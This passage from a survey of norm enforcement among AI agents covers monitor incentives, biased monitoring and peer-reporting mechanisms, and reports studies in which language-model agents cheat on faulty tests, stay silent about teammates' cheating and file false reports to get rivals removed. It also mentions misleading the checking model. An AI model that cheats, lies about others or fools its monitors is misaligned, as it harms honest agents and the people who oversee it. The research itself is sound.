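2. A bad post then earns nothing and a good one earns 1, so nobody submits bad posts.
3. Monitors therefore never find anything to earn tokens from. Since checking takes effort, they stop, or volunteer and report that all is well without looking.
4. If nobody checks, a bad post earns more than a good one, so agents start submitting bad posts. This contradicts step 2.

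The proof depends on paying only for violations found. If the site paid for every check, it would need a way to tell whether the monitor had looked. The model doesn't include planted fake violations, which might also avoid the problem by giving monitors something to find even if nobody cheated.

### Paying monitors by tolerating some violations

Although the site can't eliminate violations, it can make them rare. If a bad post is worth κ and monitors check a share D of posts, a bad post earns κ(1 − D) on average. Agents are indifferent between good and bad posts when this equals 1, which happens when

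D = 1 − 1/κ.

If κ is 4, for example, monitors should check 75% of posts. The site must wait until an agent has submitted a post before deciding whether to check it, because an agent that knew nobody would check its post would always submit something bad.

Indifferent agents are equally willing to cheat often or rarely, so the designer needs a way to steer them towards a chosen rate β\*. Suppose this is 2%. A monitor that finds a violation then earns 1/β\*, or 50 tokens, which again averages one token per check. The site announces that it will track the actual share of bad submissions, β, and check posts with probability

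1 − β\* / (βκ).

If bad submissions rise to 4%, the site checks 87.5% of posts, and cheating no longer brings a gain on average. If they fall to 1%, the site checks only 50% of posts, and a bad post earns 2 on average. The site encourages cheating when there is too little of it because monitors would otherwise earn too little to keep checking. At the target rate of 2%, a quarter of bad submissions, or 0.5% of all submissions, escape a check.

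In theory, the site can set β\* arbitrarily low, but lowering it makes the monitors' rewards larger but rarer. A target of 0.1% would pay monitors 1,000 tokens for roughly one check in a thousand. The proof that the scheme is stable assumes many agents who are patient enough to wait for such rewards.

Tokens must also stay in circulation, because nobody volunteers if agents have too many, and agents can't post if they have too few. Posters therefore pay their token to a randomly chosen agent, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. Alechina and colleagues found in simulations that 1,000 agents were enough to keep the distribution of tokens stable. But the researchers programmed these agents to volunteer whenever they had fewer than five tokens, so the simulations don't show that agents would choose this strategy themselves. In the accidental case, a site where nobody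 ever checks is also an equilibrium.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate when monitoring is worthwhile. If κ is 4 and each check costs the monitor 0.1, monitoring is worthwhile only if a violation does the site more than about 3.1 units of harm. Below that, the agents' gains from bad posts outweigh the harm.

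All this assumes that a monitor can prove a violation to everyone else. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption for communities such as Wikipedia, where people can reasonably disagree about borderline cases. A random committee votes on each submission, and members who disagree with the majority lose a token. Members who agree that a submission is bad earn a reward. The reward is set so that members who vote without looking at submissions lose tokens on average.

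If each of ten members independently errs 10% of the time, a majority will wrongly approve only about one bad submission in 7,000, but each submission needs ten checks. Members could also avoid the work by all voting "acceptable" every time, since nobody would then disagree with the majority. Alechina and colleagues expect honest voting to prevail because most members want the community's standards upheld, a motive that doesn't come from the payments.

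### Behaviour that changes where nobody is watching

A monitor that tries to detect the most violations may fail to prevent the most. Suppose drivers in two streets face the same rewards as the agent in the no-parking example, and a warden can notice 70% of violations in one street or 35% in each. If the warden divides the time equally, the detection rate in both streets is above the threshold of one third, so nobody parks illegally. If the warden stays in one street, drivers will park illegally in the other. But a warden judged by the number of violations detected would get no credit for dividing the time, because there would be none to detect.

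Sometimes it is better to watch one street than to split the time equally. If the warden could notice only 60% of violations in one street or 30% in each of two, splitting the time would deter nobody, while watching one street would deter drivers there. Both results assume that drivers know the detection rates and all have the same threshold for being deterred.

The tests by Criado and Such could not measure deterrence, because their simulated agents never reacted to the monitor. Krzisch and colleagues, by contrast, assume that agents never break a norm when the monitors can detect the violation. Agents that knew where the monitors were could still safely break any norm whose violation would go undetected. Moving sensors at random would keep agents from knowing which violations could be detected, but it would also make missed obligations harder to prove.

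### Records that reflect where the monitor looked

Selective watching also distorts the record of who breaks norms. Suppose agents A and B each commit 100 violations a month, and the monitor happens to watch A 60% of the time and B 40%. It records 60 violations by A and 40 by B. If it divides next month's attention in proportion to these records, it will get the same result again, so A keeps looking worse than B even though they behave the same. If the monitor instead gives all its attention to the agent with more recorded violations, it will never catch B again.

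Criado and Such avoid this in their basic method by ranking agents according to what they could do next and assuming that all are equally likely to violate norms. They suggest, however, that a monitor could give more weight to agents it has seen break norms more often. To do this safely, the monitor must divide each agent's recorded violations by the share of time it watched that agent. This gives 60 / 0.6 = 100 for the first agent and 40 / 0.4 = 100 for the second, so they break norms equally often. The correction works only if the monitor has recorded whom it watched and has watched every agent at least occasionally, so it should reserve some checks for agents chosen at random.

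Paying monitors for each violation they find could make the bias worse if they could choose their targets, because they would all prefer agents with bad records. In the token scheme, the site picks the monitor for each post at random from the volunteers, and it decides whether to order a check without regard to who submitted the post.

Gaps in monitoring can also mislead agents that learn norms from sanctions. If the classifier built by Vinitsky and colleagues were trained on data from a street that the parking warden never visited, it would classify parking there as allowed.

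## Peer reporting, false accusations and sanctions

A monitor that has estimated the probability of a violation still has to decide whether to impose a sanction. Let p be the probability that the agent broke the norm without justification, B the benefit of sanctioning a violator, and C the harm of sanctioning an agent that did nothing wrong. Compared with doing nothing, a sanction is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × C

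on average. This is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

If a wrongful fine does four times as much harm as a deserved one does good, the authority should fine a driver only when the probability that the violation was unjustified is above 80%. Based on the roadside camera's evidence, that probability was 84%, which is enough for a fine. For a speeding taxi on its way to a hospital, it was 23%, but it rose to 64% when other speeders started driving past the hospital to avoid fines. This is still below the threshold, so the authority should fine nobody on that route, even though nearly two-thirds of the speeders there have no emergency on board. To stop those speeders, it needs better evidence or a milder sanction with a lower threshold.

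Estimating p is harder when the evidence comes from agents that gain from the sanction. Suppose honest agents' reports are right 90% of the time and hostile agents' reports are right 50% of the time. If hostile agents file three-quarters of all reports, only 60% of reports are right. With a threshold of 80%, a platform that acted on every report would do more harm than good, but it could safely act on the honest agents' reports if it could identify them.

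### Agents that report their competitors

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested peer reporting in three simulated environments where language-model agents compete.

| Environment | What agents do | What they compete for | Where the norms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Post advertisements for a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
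| Chatbot | Answer the same request as a rival | Votes from five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies |
| Fishing | Choose how many fish to take from a shared lake | Fish, until the stock collapses | A United Nations code on responsible fishing |

Each simulation had between 4 and 64 agents, half of them good and half bad, and ran for up to 15 rounds. In every round, agents could report others and give a reason. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing more.

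The researchers made bad agents by fine-tuning some models on insecure code and bad advice, which were unrelated to the three environments, and by prompting others to win at any cost. Some of these prompts hinted at false reporting or explicitly described it. To make good agents, the researchers either fine-tuned models on matching sets of secure code and good advice or gave them a friendly prompt.

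The fine-tuned bad agents broke more norms than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of their reports was also false, although nobody had trained or told them to abuse reporting. One marketing agent reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". When the platform removed every reported agent, it removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

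In the fishing environment, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violators. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those who take too many fish. Fishing agents could also see what everyone had caught, which makes accurate reports easier, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Agents prompted to win at any cost did file false reports there, so many that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

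The researchers decided which reports were false by having a language model judge every agent's conduct. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents, and most disagreements were violations it had missed. The more expensive judge found violations by 13% of the agents that the cheaper one had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in fishing, so some reports counted as false were probably true. These errors are unlikely to explain the difference between good and bad agents, because the same judge assessed the reports of both.

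### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for turning reports into removals.

| Mechanism | What the platform does with a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused |
| Checked | Asks a small model to check the report, and removes the accused if the model is sure of a violation |
| Backfire | Does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report |
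| RepVote | Adds up the reliability scores of everyone who has reported the accused, and asks for a check only when the total reaches a threshold |
| EscRepVote | Does the same, but lowers a reporter's score more steeply with each false report |

The checking model reads the reporter's reason and the accused's public actions over the last three rounds. It has only 0.6 billion parameters, because checking every report with a large model would take a lot of compute.

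A reporter's reliability score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has upheld. Under RepVote, the penalty is f, the number of reports that the checker has rejected. A fixed triple penalty would be 3f. EscRepVote adds 3 for the first false report, 6 for the second and 9 for the third, which makes

penalty = 3 × f(f + 1) / 2.

Every agent starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold for a check, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. The next table shows what happens to an agent with three false reports and no valid ones.

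| Penalty | Calculation | Score | Reports from such agents needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (RepVote) | 2 / (3 + 3) | 0.33 | 2 |
| Triple | 2 / (3 + 9) | 0.17 | 4 |
| Escalating triple (EscRepVote) | 2 / (3 + 18) | 0.10 | 7 |

The escalating penalty is meant to stop agents from repairing their reputations by mixing false reports with valid ones. After ten false reports, an agent needs 20 valid ones to return to a score of 2/3 under the symmetric penalty, 60 under the triple penalty and 330 under the escalating one. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if a fixed share of an agent's reports is false, however small, its score under EscRepVote eventually falls to zero.

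That proof also applies to honest agents that make mistakes. If the checker upholds 90% of an agent's reports, the agent's score after 100 reports would be 0.89 under RepVote but only 0.36 under EscRepVote. Fifteen rounds may be too few for this to matter, but a platform that ran for months would eventually ignore its most active honest reporters unless it let old mistakes expire.

These scores also probably don't deter agents from lying. The agents could see which others the platform had removed, but they received no direct feedback on whose reports it had checked or rejected. An agent that doesn't know its reputation has fallen has no reason to stop lying. The scores probably work instead by making false reports harmless.

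### How the five compared

The researchers tested all five mechanisms in each environment against fine-tuned agents and three kinds of prompted agents, for a total of 12 settings. Their measure compares the share of violators removed during a simulation with the share of compliant agents removed. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest of 12 | Settings won |
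|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

No mechanism performed best in every setting. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its worst result was well above random. In eight settings, it also used less of the checking model's time than Checked did.

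Backfire won more settings than EscRepVote, and every setting it won had agents whose prompts pointed them towards false reporting. These agents file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. But it also removes good agents after a single mistake, whether theirs or the checker's, and it did worse than chance in the chatbot environment with fine-tuned agents. EscRepVote never removes an agent for reporting falsely. This protects honest reporters, but an agent that follows every other norm can lie about its rivals indefinitely and lose only its influence.

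Small differences between the scores mean little. When the researchers tested other penalty sizes, they ran EscRepVote again with half as many repetitions. Its score for fine-tuned marketing agents rose from 2.76 to 3.40, and its score for chatbots told only to win fell from 3.93 to 3.13. In some settings, EscRepVote's lead over RepVote is smaller than these changes.

The simulations also split agents evenly into good and bad, whereas many agents on a real platform would misbehave only occasionally. An attacker could target the checking model itself, for instance by writing a reason designed to mislead it. A few bad agents tried to recruit others to report a third party, or threatened to report a competitor, but the theory behind the scores covers only one reporter at a time. An agent with a low score might also return under a new name and start again at 2/3.

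### When agents stay silent

Agents in those simulations knew they could report violations. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether agents report violations unprompted. They gave teams of three agents programming tasks with a faulty test. In 140 teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated to pass its own test.

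Only 30% of the 420 agents in these teams mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of cases, and the five other models in at most 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, so it had nothing to report. Telling agents that a human auditor read the chat made little difference (31% against 29%). The Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. If this pattern is general, peer reporting will be weakest in the groups where cheating is most common.

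Evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is mixed. *MoltNet* (2026) examined 60 communities that discussed a token-trading scheme whose automated posts had flooded other parts of the site, and found complaints in half. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that agents objected more often to posts that urged others to act than to other posts, but endorsements outnumbered objections overall. Votes were a poor signal of harmful content, as *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

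Reporting can also be inconvenient and dangerous. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town of ten Grok agents that could punch, intimidate, rob and burn down buildings. Agents filed 16 reports per 100 crimes when they had to walk to a police station to report, and 32 per 100 when they could report from anywhere. Offenders often turned on those who reported them. In the runs where agents could report from anywhere, those that had reported a crime were later the victims of 32 crimes.

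### Punishing others at one's own expense

Peers can also impose sanctions themselves. Economists study this with a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player does better by keeping their own money. In experiments with people, contributions tend to fall over time unless players can pay to punish those who give little.

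Language models haven't reliably behaved this way. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or to give that member one. People in an earlier experiment had punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Llama 3.3 70B contributed as much as people did, nearly 19 tokens out of 20, but punished only 0.06 times per reward. OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed much less. All these models are now old.

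Punishment can also backfire. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage slightly lowered contributions, and some models punished the most generous players. They don't seem to have been retaliating, since being punished in one round hardly predicted whom or how much an agent punished in the next. A newcomer that learned norms from these sanctions would conclude that generosity was forbidden. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round of this game, but none did by the end.

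How readily models punish depends heavily on the set-up. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents without individual personas punished unfairness every time. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents told to punish defectors identified them reliably, but when they set the penalties themselves, the penalties were too small to stop defection from spreading. Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer leaving punishment to an authority. Across 30 runs of *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups that deliberated about rules never proposed that members pay to punish one another, only that the system impose penalties.

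In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared several institutions in a market of 18 traders running on DeepSeek-V3. Traders could cheat by taking goods without delivering their own. The researchers added programmed cheats after 50, 100 and 150 of the 200 rounds.

| Institution | Honest traders' total gain | Gain in the first 50 rounds |
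|---|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out trades for both sides | 1,556 | 359 |
| A regulator with escalating penalties | 1,288 | 318 |
| Communication only | 1,209 | 318 |
| A court that hears complaints | 852 | 206 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 | 189 |

Ng and Shen attribute the punishment market's last place to free-riding, as each trader left the cost of punishment to others. Free-riding can't fully explain the result. If nobody had punished anyone, the market would have worked like the one with communication only, yet its traders earned far less than traders there, even before the programmed cheats arrived. Either traders did punish one another, to little benefit, or the gap is partly chance, which is a real possibility because the study ran each institution only once. The mediator did best and never had to judge anyone, because traders who both used it could not cheat.

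### Graduated sanctions

A platform can respond to a report about a taxi operator with a warning, a suspension or a permanent ban, and the best choice depends on how sure it is that the report is true. The next table uses invented values for these three sanctions. A warning has a benefit of 1 if deserved and a harm of 0.5 if not. The figures are 4 and 8 for a suspension, and 10 and 40 for a permanent ban.

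| Probability of a violation | Warning | Suspension | Ban | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | −0.2 | −5.2 | −28.5 | None |
| 64% | 0.5 | −0.3 | −8.0 | Warning |
| 84% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Suspension |
| 95% | 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.5 | Ban |

A sanction's threshold shows only whether the sanction is better than doing nothing. At 84%, the ban is above its threshold of 80%, but a suspension is slightly better than the ban.

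Institutions can also increase sanctions for repeated violations. Ng and Shen's regulator first warned traders, then fined them 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally suspended them for three rounds. Traders moved back down this scale after two rounds without a violation. Cheating in more than 40% of recent trades could trigger a sanction, so the rule tolerated occasional cheating. Completing fewer than two trades in five rounds could also trigger one, which could punish a trader that others were avoiding for no good reason.

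Mild sanctions work only if they deter agents or restrict their actions. In the Grok town, one agent, Anchor, had a profile with the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. After a sanction, the offender typically committed another crime within one simulated hour.

The incentives were also weak. An agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Even if every report led to a sanction, agents would have had to report more than 38% (80/210) of these acts for intimidation to lose points on average, but they reported about a third. Hyland-Wood and colleagues doubt that a harsher penalty would have changed Anchor's behaviour, because in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed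 to create. The other agents committed 11 crimes when every action went into a signed record that could prove a report, compared with 28 when proof depended on witnesses. They may have responded to the record or just to being told in the prompt that a reported crime was always proven.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, allows for agents that forget their sanctions. The sanctions rise from a warning to a limit on how often an agent can act, then suspension and finally a ban. An agent with no memory between sessions cannot learn from a warning, but a limit still slows the damage, and the agent's operator may notice the limit. The protocol also lets agents and operators look up their current standing, so an agent that has forgotten a sanction can find out about it.

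### Appeals and wrongful exclusion

The harm of a wrongful ban depends on how long it lasts. An agent that Ye and Steinhardt's platform removed after the third of 15 rounds lost 12 rounds of rewards and could not appeal. A wrongful ban can also hide the mistake behind it, because an excluded agent cannot show that it would have complied. After a suspension, the agent returns and its behavior gives the platform new evidence.

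Suppose a platform bans 100 agents, each with an 84% probability of being a violator, and they all appeal. A reviewer overturns 90% of the wrongful bans and 10% of the deserved ones. About 14 of the 16 innocent agents return, along with 8 of the 84 violators. If a deserved ban is worth 1 and a wrongful one −4, the appeals raise the total value of the bans from 20 to about 69, not counting the work of reviewing or the harm done before the appeals are decided.

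This assumes that the reviewer makes different mistakes from the original judge. A reviewer using the same model and the same evidence would probably repeat the judge's errors. A reviewer with a stake in the outcome could be worse than none. In another experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided their agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the platform and judge all reports. This host, which they programmed to cheat, upheld all 55 of its own false reports and none of the 42 complaints about its agents' crimes. When each organisation checked a shared signed record instead, none of the same false reports succeeded.

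The cheating was scripted, so these figures show how much damage a corrupt judge can do, not how likely one is. The researchers also helped design the record-keeping system they tested. Surprisingly, the agents in the other two organisations kept complaining to the host, with 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and never proposed removing any of its agents, so a designer can't rely on agents to notice that a judge is biased.

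A fee would discourage hopeless appeals but might also discourage good ones. Ng and Shen's court charged 1 point to file a complaint, awarded 3 points if the complaint succeeded and imposed a fine of 2 if it failed. A victim would therefore gain 2 points or lose 3 overall, and should have filed whenever the chance of success was above 60%. The court decided cases from a public ledger of trades, so a true complaint should nearly always have succeeded. According to Ng and Shen, the fee and the risk of a fine still deterred traders, who rarely filed complaints against cheats.

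To appeal, an accused agent also needs to know the case against it, not only that it has been banned. But naming the reporter risks the kind of retaliation seen in the Grok town. A platform can disclose the disputed act and the norm while withholding the reporter's name, although the accused can easily guess who reported it if only one other agent saw the act.
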